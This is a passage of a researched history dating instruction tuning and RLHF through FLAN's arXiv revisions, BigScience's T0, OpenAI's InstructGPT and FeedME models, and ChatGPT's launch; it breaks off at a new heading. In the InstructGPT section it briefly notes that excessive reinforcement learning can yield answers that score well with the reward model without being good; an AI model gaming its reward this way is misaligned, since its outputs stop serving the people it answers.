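
The FLAN paper's revisions are unusually well documented because Wei and colleagues listed their changes at the end. That list and arXiv's time stamps show roughly when each finding entered the paper.

| Version | Date | File size | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 September 2021 | 488 KB | First public text |
| 2 | 5 October 2021 | 850 KB | Few-shot tests, more results, a check for test questions in the pretraining data |
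| 3 | 4 November 2021 | 850 KB | Corrected number of pretraining tokens |
| 4 | 2 December 2021 | 999 KB | Answers to common questions, sample outputs, newer related papers |
| 5 | 8 February 2022 | 1,230 KB | Comparison with another Google model, GLaM; new main figure |

The second version changed the paper's content more than any other revision. It added a 20th win over GPT-3, on TriviaQA. Wei and colleagues had first tested FLAN on 11,313 questions, where it averaged 55.0. On the 7,993 questions used for GPT-3, FLAN averaged 66.5, just ahead of GPT-3's 64.3. The correction made the comparison fairer but didn't change the model, so the 20th win isn't evidence of progress between September and October.

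Version 3 shows the risk of relying on the list alone. The only change listed for it is a correction to the size of the pretraining data, from 2.81 to 2.49 trillion tokens, but the same correction is also listed under version 2. Perhaps the researchers missed one mention the first time. The unchanged file size is consistent with a very small edit in November.

Version 4 causes the most trouble for anyone tracing influences, because Wei and colleagues updated its discussion of related work with papers that had appeared since their first preprint. The final text therefore covers T0 and MetaICL, an October 2021 method for training a model to learn from examples in its prompt. They state that both came later, but the bibliography has no such note and lists T0 under ICLR 2021, although the conference accepted it for 2022.

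The T0 paper was not yet public when FLAN's September text appeared, so it cannot have influenced that text. A program that extracts citations would still find that each paper cites the other, which could wrongly suggest that the influence was mutual.

The list of changes for version 5 is incomplete. It mentions GLaM, which Google described in December 2021, but the final bibliography also cites January 2022 papers on LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and on chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting models to reason in steps. These citations must have been added after version 4, as was the one to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

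Even the references to work from April 2021 may be later additions, because Wei and colleagues extended the related-work section in version 2. The latest version is the right source for FLAN's scores, but only the first version is good evidence of what they had read by September.

### When work on FLAN began

Nobody seems to have published a start date for FLAN, and we can't infer one from the computing time. At about 60 hours each, training ten models one after another on a single 128-core machine would have taken 600 hours, or 25 days. Using several machines at once would have taken less. The side experiments needed further runs, and some runs presumably failed, since the researchers thank four colleagues for help with debugging. But if the project lasted many months, computing time is unlikely to be the main reason.

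Human work probably took longer. Four people converted the 62 datasets, and the team had to write about 620 templates, ten for each dataset. The design also changed during the project. Bosma wrote the first implementation, and Kelvin Guu proposed the task clusters. The team thanks Ellie Pavlick, a language researcher, for comments on the study design "during the middle stages of the project". A project with middle stages in which the design was still open to comment probably lasted more than a few weeks, though its exact length is hard to estimate.

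FLAN used the same LaMDA-PT base models as a study of program writing that Austin and colleagues posted to arXiv in August 2021. Bosma and Quoc Le worked on both. The models therefore existed by August, and probably by early summer or before, since Austin and colleagues needed time to run their experiments. This is only a limited check on FLAN's dates, because work on its templates and datasets could have started before the final base model was ready.

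Two participants have described how they came to the project. Bosma traces a career in language models to a "20% project" (Google's term for a side project done during working hours) that helped train Google Brain's first large language model. This explains why Bosma would have had early access to such a model, but not when the idea arose.

In *Jason Wei Statement of Purpose*, Wei describes working on a writing tool that could rewrite text in any style a user named. Wei was struck that a language model could do this with no examples, and wondered whether a small amount of supervised training would improve zero-shot performance on many other tasks.

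The writing tool is almost certainly related to a paper on style transfer that Wei wrote with Emily Reif and others. That paper is also on arXiv from September 2021, but its arXiv number is over 2,000 higher than FLAN's. If the identification is right, the project that inspired FLAN reached arXiv after FLAN did, so the preprint dates put the two projects in the wrong order.

Wei's account is limited evidence because a statement of purpose is meant to present a career as a logical sequence. Wei was also describing a personal route to the project, and the paper credits the original idea to Bosma. But Wei wrote the account soon after the events, since it describes FLAN as "my most recent project".

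Work most plausibly began in the first half of 2021, about two to eight months before the preprint. This is a judgement based on the amount of work and the age of the base models. A start in late 2020 would also fit everything the researchers have written.

### How BigScience trained T0

T0 came from a working group of BigScience, a year-long project to study large language models in public, outside the big technology companies. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started the project, and it grew to 600 researchers from 50 countries.

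Sanh and colleagues started from the 11-billion-parameter T5. Google had trained T5 to fill gaps in text, which is a poor match for answering requests, so the team used a variant with extra training on ordinary text prediction. They then tuned it on datasets rewritten as prompts. By coincidence, their training and test collection also had 62 datasets in 12 types of task, though they defined the types differently from Google.

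T0 differed from FLAN mainly in its prompts and tests. BigScience built a tool for writing prompt templates and invited contributions, rather than having a small team write them all. Thirty-six people at 24 institutions took part. The instructions to contributors encouraged variety. For example, one prompt has the user pose as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. The public collection eventually held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

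Sanh and colleagues held out four types of task at once and tested a single model on all of them, which is closer to how people use a model in practice. But their training data included paraphrase detection, which the FLAN team had excluded when testing on one of those four types because they considered the two too similar.

T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score over all their prompts, a stricter standard than reporting the best score. At least one version of T0 also beat Google's comparison models on 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests.

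T0 scored below GPT-3 on two of the 11 datasets, Winogrande and HellaSwag, both of which involve finishing a text. FLAN had also scored below GPT-3 on these. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from HellaSwag, T0's median score rose from about 34% to 58%, which supports the FLAN team's explanation that instructions help little on such tasks. The same change made no real difference on Winogrande, so the explanation is incomplete.

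They also tested how much GPT-3 depends on wording by giving it ten versions of the RTE task through OpenAI's API. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, and the other nine scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. This was only one task, but it illustrates well the problem customers had with the base model.

The two papers conflict most clearly on model size. Google found that instruction tuning harmed an 8-billion-parameter model, while BigScience saw gains with only 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's gap-filling training may have made it a better starting point than a pure text predictor, and that their more varied prompts may also have helped. Their finding that more prompts per dataset improved results, whereas extra templates had made almost no difference to FLAN, gives some support to the second explanation. Neither team ran an experiment to separate the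 two.

If instruction tuning worked only above some size between 8 and 68 billion parameters, only a few companies could have discovered it. T0 showed that a group able to tune a public 3-billion-parameter model could have found at least part of the effect.

T0 also needed a modest amount of computing. A single run took 27 hours on a machine with 512 processor cores, and all the runs for the paper took about 270 hours, or 11 days. Google supplied the computing time through a programme for outside researchers.

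### Both papers on the ICLR calendar

Most revisions to both papers fall close to a stage in ICLR's review process. The dates below are in UTC where the source gives a time.

| Date | Event | Days after FLAN's first preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2021 | FLAN, version 1 | 0 |
| 29 September | ICLR deadline for abstracts | 26 |
| 5 October | FLAN, version 2 | 32 |
| 6 October | ICLR deadline for papers | 33 |
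| 15 October | T0, version 1 | 42 |
| 4 November | FLAN, version 3 | 62 |
| 9 November | ICLR releases reviews to authors | 67 |
| 22 November | Last day for authors to revise | 80 |
| 2 December | FLAN, version 4 | 90 |
| 13 December | T0, version 2 | 101 |
| 24 January 2022 | ICLR announces decisions | 143 |
| 8 February | FLAN, version 5 | 158 |
| 17 March | T0, version 3 | 195 |
| 25–29 April | Conference | 234–238 |

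The second version of FLAN reached arXiv less than 22 hours before the paper deadline, so its additions were very probably part of the conference submission. Version 3 appeared before the reviews came out, so it cannot have been a response to them. Version 4 appeared 23 days after the reviews. Its new section of questions and answers looks like a response to reviewers, but readers outside the conference could have asked the same questions. Version 5 came 15 days after the decisions and was probably close to the final conference text.

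Google publicised the work before ICLR announced its decisions. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) appeared on the company's research blog on 6 October, the day of the deadline in UTC. A Stanford seminar on 20 January 2022, four days before the decisions, was devoted to the paper by Wei and colleagues. The preprint had been public for 234 days when the conference opened.

The ICLR deadline is more useful for dating T0, whose preprint came after it. Sanh and colleagues posted the preprint on 15 October, but they must have submitted a full paper to ICLR by the start of 6 October, so a complete text existed at least nine days before the preprint appeared. Measured between complete texts, the gap between FLAN and T0 was at most 33 days instead of 42, and it could have been zero if the T0 team had finished a draft by early September.

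An earlier deadline is further evidence. In its call for papers, ICLR required a genuine abstract by 28 September, Pacific time, and did not allow changes to the author list after that. BigScience made prompt writers authors if they contributed at least three accepted datasets. If it applied this rule before submitting, most of the prompt writers had already qualified by 28 September.

The surviving author lists fit this reading. The conference's list for Sanh and colleagues has 40 names. The final arXiv paper adds Michael McKenna and Tali Bers, as one would expect if they qualified after the conference list closed.

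T0's later versions are less informative. The second came a week after the planned end of reviewing, and the third 52 days after the decisions. ICLR selected the paper as a spotlight, a distinction above ordinary acceptance, but anyone who wanted to build on it had been able to do so since the first preprint, 192 days before the conference.

### When outsiders could run the models

With the FLAN paper, Google released code for loading the training data but did not release the 137-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues note that a model of this size is expensive to run.

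BigScience released the T0 models along with its prompts and its tool for writing them. The latest plausible release date is 17 March 2022, because the version of the paper from that day links to all the trained models, but the release may well have accompanied the October preprint. Either way, T0 gave researchers an instruction-tuned model they could download and inspect months before Google offered one.

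Google's first public FLAN model was Flan-T5, which used FLAN's name and method but a different base model. The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* describes how Google Brain tuned the open-source T5, along with two of its larger models, on 1,836 tasks. Flan-T5's release is usually dated to October 2022, but this date is provisional because it is less firmly documented than the arXiv dates. If it is right, the public first got a FLAN model 393 to 423 days after the FLAN preprint and 30 to 60 days before ChatGPT.

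Google's researchers had a working model in September 2021, and the public T5 that Flan-T5 started from was already available then, so this gap does not show how long Google needed to make the idea usable. The researchers spent part of the year expanding the method from 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks. It is unclear how much of the remaining time was due to technical work and how much to the company's choices about what to release.

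### Were FLAN and T0 independent discoveries?

Two groups arrived at instruction tuning within weeks of each other, which suggests that the method had become fairly easy to find. By 2021, GPT-3 had shown that a large model could attempt tasks from a description alone, T5 was free to download, and public libraries held dozens of datasets in standard formats, all of which made instruction tuning easier. Google took its 62 datasets from one such library, and BigScience took its datasets from another.

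Sanh and colleagues describe FLAN as concurrent work. Authors have an obvious reason to describe a rival's earlier paper this way, and the conference's rules made it easy. ICLR's reviewer guide counted papers as contemporaneous if they had appeared at a peer-reviewed venue since 5 June 2021, and allowed authors to be excused for not knowing about papers available only on arXiv. Under that rule, neither team had to compare its work even with Natural Instructions, which had been on arXiv since April, though both cited it.

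The dates are better evidence than the label that T0 did not start as a response to FLAN. Only 25 days passed between FLAN's preprint and the deadline for T0's abstract. If BigScience had started T0 in response to FLAN, it would have had to build its prompt-writing tool, recruit dozens of volunteers, check their prompts and train at least some of its models in little more than a month. That is conceivable but very unlikely, so T0 was almost certainly well under way when the FLAN paper came out.

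Starting separately is not the same as thinking independently, however, and the two teams had several connections:

- Ellie Pavlick, who advised the FLAN team on its design, wrote a 2021 paper on prompts with Albert Webson, one of T0's lead researchers.
- Colin Raffel, who proposed T0's research direction, was the lead author of the T5 paper. Two of its other authors, Noam Shazeer and Adam Roberts, helped debug FLAN.
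- Brian Lester, a FLAN author, led the work that produced the variant of T5 used for T0.
- T0's authors thank Ruiqi Zhong, who led the meta-tuning paper of April 2021, for early discussions.

These connections are normal in a small field and don't show that anyone passed on the idea, but they mean that FLAN and T0 should not count as two fully separate pieces of evidence. The last connection is perhaps the most important, because it links T0 to earlier published work rather than to Google. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, linked FLAN to the same work, describing FLAN as the meta-tuning approach applied to a much larger model and extended from answering questions to following instructions.

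The preprints also appeared within six weeks of each other partly because both teams were aiming at the same ICLR deadline. This would have brought the papers close together even if one team had thought of the idea a year before the other. Better evidence that the field was ready for the idea comes from the longer series of papers by different groups, from *Learning from Task Descriptions* in November 2020, through the three papers of April 2021, to FLAN and T0.

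*The Flan Collection* (Longpre and Roberts, 2023), a later Google paper, says that FLAN "introduced" instruction tuning and that T0, InstructGPT and others extended it. This is reasonable for the name, since Wei describes "a method that we call 'instruction tuning'", and it matches the order in which the main papers came out. But it reverses the order of use, because OpenAI's customers already had an early version of InstructGPT when the FLAN preprint appeared.

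If Google had never published FLAN, T0 would have made a very similar method public six weeks later. But T0 could not have supplied FLAN's evidence from a model with 137 billion parameters. That evidence mattered to laboratories deciding whether to tune their largest models, though OpenAI already had its own.

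## InstructGPT: in use from January 2021, described in a paper a year later

OpenAI's customers could use an instruction-following version of GPT-3 from January 2021, at least 77 days before the Natural Instructions preprint and at least 215 days before FLAN's. OpenAI did not explain publicly how it trained such models until 27 January 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues published the full account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, on arXiv on 4 March 2022.

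The early model had learned only by imitating answers that people wrote, so its use does not show that RLHF was in a product a year before OpenAI described it. The first API model for which OpenAI's documentation lists reinforcement learning appeared in late November 2022, almost nine months after the preprint. Instruction tuning and RLHF therefore need separate first-use dates.

### The announcement of January 2022

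On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in a post that its InstructGPT models had been in beta on the API "for more than a year" and were now the default. Taken literally, that means the beta began before 27 January 2021, but the phrase may be approximate. The January 2021 date comes from the post's footnote about the source of the training data.

Fortune (2022) reported the same day that customers could still choose the original GPT-3. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, compared the two models' responses to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of a web page. InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

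Only OpenAI gives January as the month of the first deployment, but outside evidence confirms the year. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had piloted InstructGPT with selected customers in 2021. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick noticed OpenAI's new "Instruct Series" while working on *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021). They decided not to test it because OpenAI had published no paper or technical documentation, so they couldn't tell which tasks the models had been trained on. At least two Instruct models appeared in succession while they were writing. A version from April 2022 still contains these remarks, but they must have written them earlier, since OpenAI's paper was public by then.

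The January date is probably right. OpenAI had some reason to claim an early date, because Google had published FLAN five months before the announcement, but a footnote about data and privacy is an odd place to claim to have been first. The way OpenAI collected its data also required an early deployment.

### The dates of the paper

| Event | Date | Days after the first deployment |
|---|---|---|
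| OpenAI announces the new default | 27 January 2022 | 361–391 |
| FLAN's fifth version cites the InstructGPT paper | 8 February 2022 | 373–403 |
| arXiv preprint | 4 March 2022 | 397–427 |
| NeurIPS opens | 28 November 2022 | 666–696 |

Leike submitted the paper to arXiv at 07:04 UTC on 4 March, and it has only one version.

However, the copy on OpenAI's server that FLAN's fifth version cites was public at least 24 days earlier. A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) still gave the server's address in its bibliography.

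The paper probably came out with the announcement on 27 January, 36 days before it reached arXiv. OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022), last updated that month, lists the paper's title under "Paper & samples". In the announcement, Leike and Ryan Lowe, the other project leader, thank their "paper co-authors". This doesn't prove that anyone could download the paper that day, but OpenAI had little reason to direct readers to a paper they couldn't open.

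OpenAI was still running experiments for the paper during the year between deployment and announcement. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 they had trained on the FLAN and T0 datasets. BigScience described T0 in October 2021, so OpenAI very probably ran that comparison between mid-October and late January 2022, more than eight months after customers got the first model.

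NeurIPS 2022 opened on 28 November, 269 days after the preprint appeared, and ran until 9 December. ChatGPT came out on the conference's third day. Dating InstructGPT by the conference would place it almost two years after its first use and make it seem to have appeared at the same time as the product that grew out of it.

The conference version is also less useful for dating the work. In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues explain that their training prompts came mainly from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which is the best evidence that a deployed model came first. When they describe the dataset in the conference version, they mention only "a commercial language model API".

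### Three stages of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. OpenAI used their work in the first two of the three training stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | What the labelers supplied | What OpenAI trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 13,000, from customers and labelers | Good answers | GPT-3, to imitate the answers |
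| Reward model | About 33,000, from customers and labelers | Rankings of model answers | A separate model, to predict the rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000, all from customers | Nothing more | The model from the first stage, to earn high scores |

In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. It was already overfitting after one pass by the usual measure, which is how well a model predicts unseen demonstrations. The researchers continued because people's ratings of its answers kept improving with more passes.

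Labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt to provide training data for the reward model. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. Ranking is much faster than showing people each pair separately.

The reward model gives every answer a score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's choice. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other and large when it scores much lower. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion took more compute and was sometimes unstable.

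In the third stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers to customers' prompts more likely. No person has to judge these answers, so this stage needs no new labels.

Too much of this training can produce answers that score well but are not good, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. To limit the problem, the researchers penalised the language model for moving too far from the model trained on demonstrations. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training. Without it, the model got worse at several academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

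The whole procedure used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. OpenAI concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which fits what Google found with LaMDA-PT's French.

### What labelers preferred

The paper's main finding was that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model's answers fit users' requests better, although it had no more knowledge than GPT-3. On typical customer requests, this better fit mattered more than GPT-3's being about 135 times larger.

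Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions narrowed the gap, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required using only a supplied text (21% of answers against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

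These preferences came from people OpenAI had hired and instructed. They should prefer a model trained on their own rankings, so the researchers also recruited labelers who had produced no training data. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This rules out the worry that the model had learned the tastes of particular individuals, but both groups came from the same two suppliers and may have shared many expectations.

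The prompts may also have biased the results, because people who chose an instruction-following model probably wrote requests that suited it. OpenAI therefore also tested prompts sent to the ordinary GPT-3 models, and labelers again preferred InstructGPT.

To compare InstructGPT with FLAN and T0, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of their datasets rather than testing Google's and BigScience's own models. This makes the comparison narrower, but it separates the effect of the data from that of the base model. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a common baseline, while the versions trained on FLAN and T0 data won 29.8% and 26.8%.

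Customers' requests help explain the gap. Almost 46% were for generated text, such as a story, and another 11% were for brainstorming. Classification and questions about a supplied passage, which are both common in academic datasets, together made up only about 6%.

Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the improvement. In the paper's ranking, the models with RLHF came first, followed by the model trained only on demonstrations, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 without one. Customers who tried the demonstration-trained model in 2021 therefore already had a model that followed requests better than a carefully prompted GPT-3.

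### Why the first model came before the paper

OpenAI needed instructions written by customers to train its next model, but few customers wrote them at first. GPT-3 responded better to unfinished documents, so developers had learned to write prompts in that form, which was the least useful for training.

OpenAI got around this by asking its labelers to write the first prompts. Some were tasks the labelers chose themselves, some paired an instruction with several examples, and others were based on uses that people had described in their applications for the API waitlist. The labelers also wrote answers, and OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT models on these demonstrations.

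OpenAI then put the models on the Playground, a web page where customers could try them without writing a program. Now that plain requests worked, people had a reason to send them. OpenAI told them in a recurring notice that it might use their data for training. The researchers removed personal information from these prompts and used them to train the models in the paper. They left out data from customers' finished products.

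The third stage of training used only customers' prompts, so the paper's RLHF models could not have existed before the earlier models had users. Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 prompts from each user, so their 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts must have come from at least 155 or so accounts.

According to another footnote in the preprint, the earlier models on the Playground, which customers were using in January 2021, "were trained only using demonstration data". Training on demonstrations is instruction tuning in the strict sense, but only the first stage of RLHF.

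OpenAI began taking waitlist applications when it announced the API on 11 June 2020, so labelers can't have written prompts based on those applications before then. The first deployment came 204 to 234 days later, in January 2021.

The idea of a more usable GPT-3 is slightly older. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an article for Scale AI, summarises a talk in which Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, recalled how the idea began. His team had been studying human feedback "for a while before GPT-3 was commercialized". When OpenAI was about to launch the API, a colleague suggested developing an easier way to interact with the models. Early experiments with reinforcement learning looked promising, and the team put more effort into it.

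Ouyang was speaking about two years after the events, and Andresen paraphrases the link to the API launch rather than quoting it. But the account agrees with Schulman's memory of changing direction after GPT-3, and with OpenAI's early offer to improve API models through feedback. The best estimate is that the product-oriented work began in May or June 2020.

### Human feedback before InstructGPT

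The training method was about three years old when OpenAI launched the API. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI traces the method to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a paper whose arXiv number dates it to June 2017. Christiano and colleagues had people compare examples of behaviour, and used the comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. InstructGPT used the same arrangement, except that people compared written answers.

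In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to train GPT-2 to continue text in a particular style and to write summaries. Stiennon and colleagues published a larger study of summarization in September 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues later copied much of its procedure. In September 2021, while the first Instruct models were in beta, several of the same researchers posted a paper on summarizing whole books.

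Several people who worked on the InstructGPT paper had also worked on the earlier research, Christiano and Leike on the 2017 paper and Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Lowe on the summarization study. InstructGPT was therefore a continuation of an existing research programme rather than a response to FLAN.

InstructGPT's main novelty was its range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as a direct application of RLHF to a broad set of language tasks, and they used requests from real customers. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, though it had not been obvious that people would agree about good answers to such varied requests. Researchers judging summaries had reached almost the same rate, 73%.

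RLHF is a much older idea than instruction tuning. The general method dates from June 2017, and its use on a language model dates from 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The use of RLHF to make a language model follow all sorts of instructions began in 2020 at the earliest, if Ouyang's memory is right, and became public in January 2022.

### How OpenAI trained the models on the API

In another footnote, OpenAI says that the API models were updated versions of those described in the paper, trained on the same human feedback but with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe in a later publication. The announcement makes it easy to miss this difference and assume that customers were using the paper's models.

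OpenAI published the clearest description in late 2022, on a web page titled "Model index for researchers". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces some of the page's entries and reports that the original was gone by April 2024. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) gives a matching description of how the older models were trained.

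| Model on the API | Training | First outside use |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Answers written by people | Probably January 2021 |
| text-davinci-001 | Answers written by people, plus top-rated model answers | Probably by 27 January 2022 |
| text-davinci-002 | The same method, starting from a newer model trained on text and code | Probably 15 March 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Late November 2022 |

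The dates for the two oldest models are inferences. OpenAI's description of davinci-instruct-beta matches that of the first deployed model, but Webson and Pavlick saw more than one Instruct model during the beta, so the name may have covered several versions. The text-davinci-001 model is the best candidate for the January 2022 default because the next model came out later.

OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 "FeedME", short for "feedback made easy". Labelers rated model answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate the answers that got the top score of 7, along with answers written by people.

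FeedME uses human judgments, but it isn't RLHF. A model trained this way sees only excellent answers and learns to copy them. With reinforcement learning, a model also produces new answers during training and learns from the scores of the poor ones. OpenAI's *Models*, a documentation page from 2023, makes the same distinction, describing text-davinci-002 as similar in ability to text-davinci-003 but "trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning".

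"Slightly different" was therefore a misleading description of the change. The announcement presents RLHF as the core technique behind InstructGPT, but the models available to customers were trained without the reinforcement learning. The footnote is accurate about the shared data, but readers could not tell from it which part of the method was missing.

The index also listed the nearest API equivalents of the models in OpenAI's papers. It matched the paper's largest demonstration-trained model with davinci-instruct-beta but gave no close match for the RLHF models. The RLHF models, which produced the headline result, apparently never became products in the form that labelers tested.

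The best first-use dates are therefore January 2021 for instruction tuning and late November 2022 for full RLHF, about 22 months apart. The RLHF date is less certain, because OpenAI could have let a few customers try an RLHF model earlier without documenting it, and nobody outside the company seems to know how it trained the second Instruct model that Webson and Pavlick noticed.

RLHF may also have affected customers indirectly. OpenAI collected the top-rated answers for FeedME from a mixture of its models. If some of those models had been through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 learned partly by copying their answers. The change in November 2022 would then be less abrupt than it appears in the table, although the earlier models would still not have been trained with RLHF themselves.

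### How outsiders misdated RLHF

Much of the confusion came from the name "InstructGPT". In the paper, it means the models that went through all three stages. In the announcement, OpenAI used it for models that customers had been testing for a year, the first of which had been through only one stage. Anyone who combined the two meanings would date RLHF on the API to January 2022 or even January 2021, 10 or 22 months too early.

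Specialists used the name loosely too. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang and colleagues tested text-davinci-001 on 30 May 2022 and reported the results as InstructGPT's. The label was reasonable because OpenAI used it too, but the results show the performance of FeedME rather than that of RLHF. In November 2022, Andresen explained the three stages of RLHF and then wrote that InstructGPT models were the default on the API, although text-davinci-003 had not yet come out.

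For much of 2022, many outside researchers also believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. Some attributed behaviors such as repeatedly giving nearly the same answer to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's index showed that the model had been trained with a different method. The researchers' observations could still be correct, but they were not evidence about what RLHF does.

Later papers contain simpler mistakes. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) says that OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002, a model for programming, on 15 March 2022. But when OpenAI introduced code-davinci-002, it named text-davinci-002 as the latest version of GPT-3. A wrong final digit would explain the error, and 15 March would then probably be the right date for text-davinci-002. It must be right to within a few weeks, because on 8 April Weights & Biases reproduced OpenAI's announcement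 in *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*.

*SMARTCAL* (2024) makes the opposite error, dating the first release of InstructGPT to November 2022, which is about right for text-davinci-003 but 22 months late for the first Instruct model. OpenAI's own usage had shifted by 2023, when its post *GPT-4 API general availability* used "InstructGPT-style" to mean "trained similarly to text-davinci-003". In the same post, OpenAI scheduled all four models in the table for retirement on 4 January 2024, so researchers can no longer check the differences by running them.

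Even OpenAI's index could mislead readers about dates, because it dated papers by their latest arXiv versions. It listed the September 2020 summarization study, an earlier use of the method, under 15 February 2022, almost a year and a half after the study first appeared and less than three weeks before the InstructGPT preprint.

The best outside evidence for the release date of text-davinci-003 comes from people who used it immediately. *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (2022), which studied the model's essays within weeks of its release, dates the release to late November 2022 and says that ChatGPT followed. It puts ChatGPT in December, slightly too late, so it is better evidence for the order of the two releases than for their exact dates.

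## ChatGPT: a launch without a paper, dated by the people who built it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and no paper, so it has no preprint date, version history or conference record. Anyone dating its development has to rely mostly on what the people who built it said afterwards.

The launch date is secure. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the thread in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that day: "today we launched ChatGPT". Weise, Metz and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech Muscles In*, say he posted the tweet in the morning. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that users in Japan crashed the site within hours. Japan is 17 hours ahead of California, so most of California's launch day fell on 1 December in Japan. A source that dates the launch to December may simply be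 using a different time zone.

Altman's anniversary message could cause the same one-day error. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) dates it to 30 November 2023. In it, Altman recalled that "a year ago tonight" staff were finishing ChatGPT for "the next morning's launch", which would put the launch on 1 December. He probably wrote the message late on 29 November in California, when it was already the 30th in New York.

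### What OpenAI disclosed at launch

In the launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with small differences in how it collected the data. Its trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult replies that a model suggested. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues.

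To train the reward model, OpenAI used conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then applied reinforcement learning and repeated the process several times.

The post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

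OpenAI credited more than 80 people with working on ChatGPT, including nearly all the employees who later gave interviews about the launch. But it didn't say when they started, how many conversations the trainers wrote, or how long anyone outside the company had been testing the model.

### GPT-3.5 and the two meanings of InstructGPT

The only development date in the post is for the base model. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3, and said that this model had finished training in early 2022.

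The API release of text-davinci-002 probably narrows this range. This instruction-following model, which also had a newer base than GPT-3, reached customers on about 15 March 2022. If ChatGPT had the same base, that base was trained before then. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model. This supports the March limit only if he meant text-davinci-002 by "InstructGPT". By 2023, people were using that name for models built on either GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

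Probably because of this double meaning, Heaven's article mistakenly describes InstructGPT, released in January 2022, as an earlier fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI made the January models from GPT-3. A base model has to exist before anyone can tune it, so a reader who trusted the article would conclude that OpenAI had finished GPT-3.5 by January 2022.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the "same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT launched 260 days, or about eight and a half months, after the probable release date of text-davinci-002. It launched 307 days after 27 January 2022, when OpenAI made its Instruct models the default, but those models had the older base. Leike was either rounding up or counting from January. His remark is good evidence that most of ChatGPT's abilities were on sale well before the launch,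 but it is too imprecise to use as a measurement.

John Schulman, who led the project, also said in the same article that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ much on standard benchmarks. The article describes ChatGPT as a more polished version of a "two-year-old technology", but that is only right if one counts from GPT-3, since ChatGPT's own base model was less than a year old.

### Who gave an account, and when

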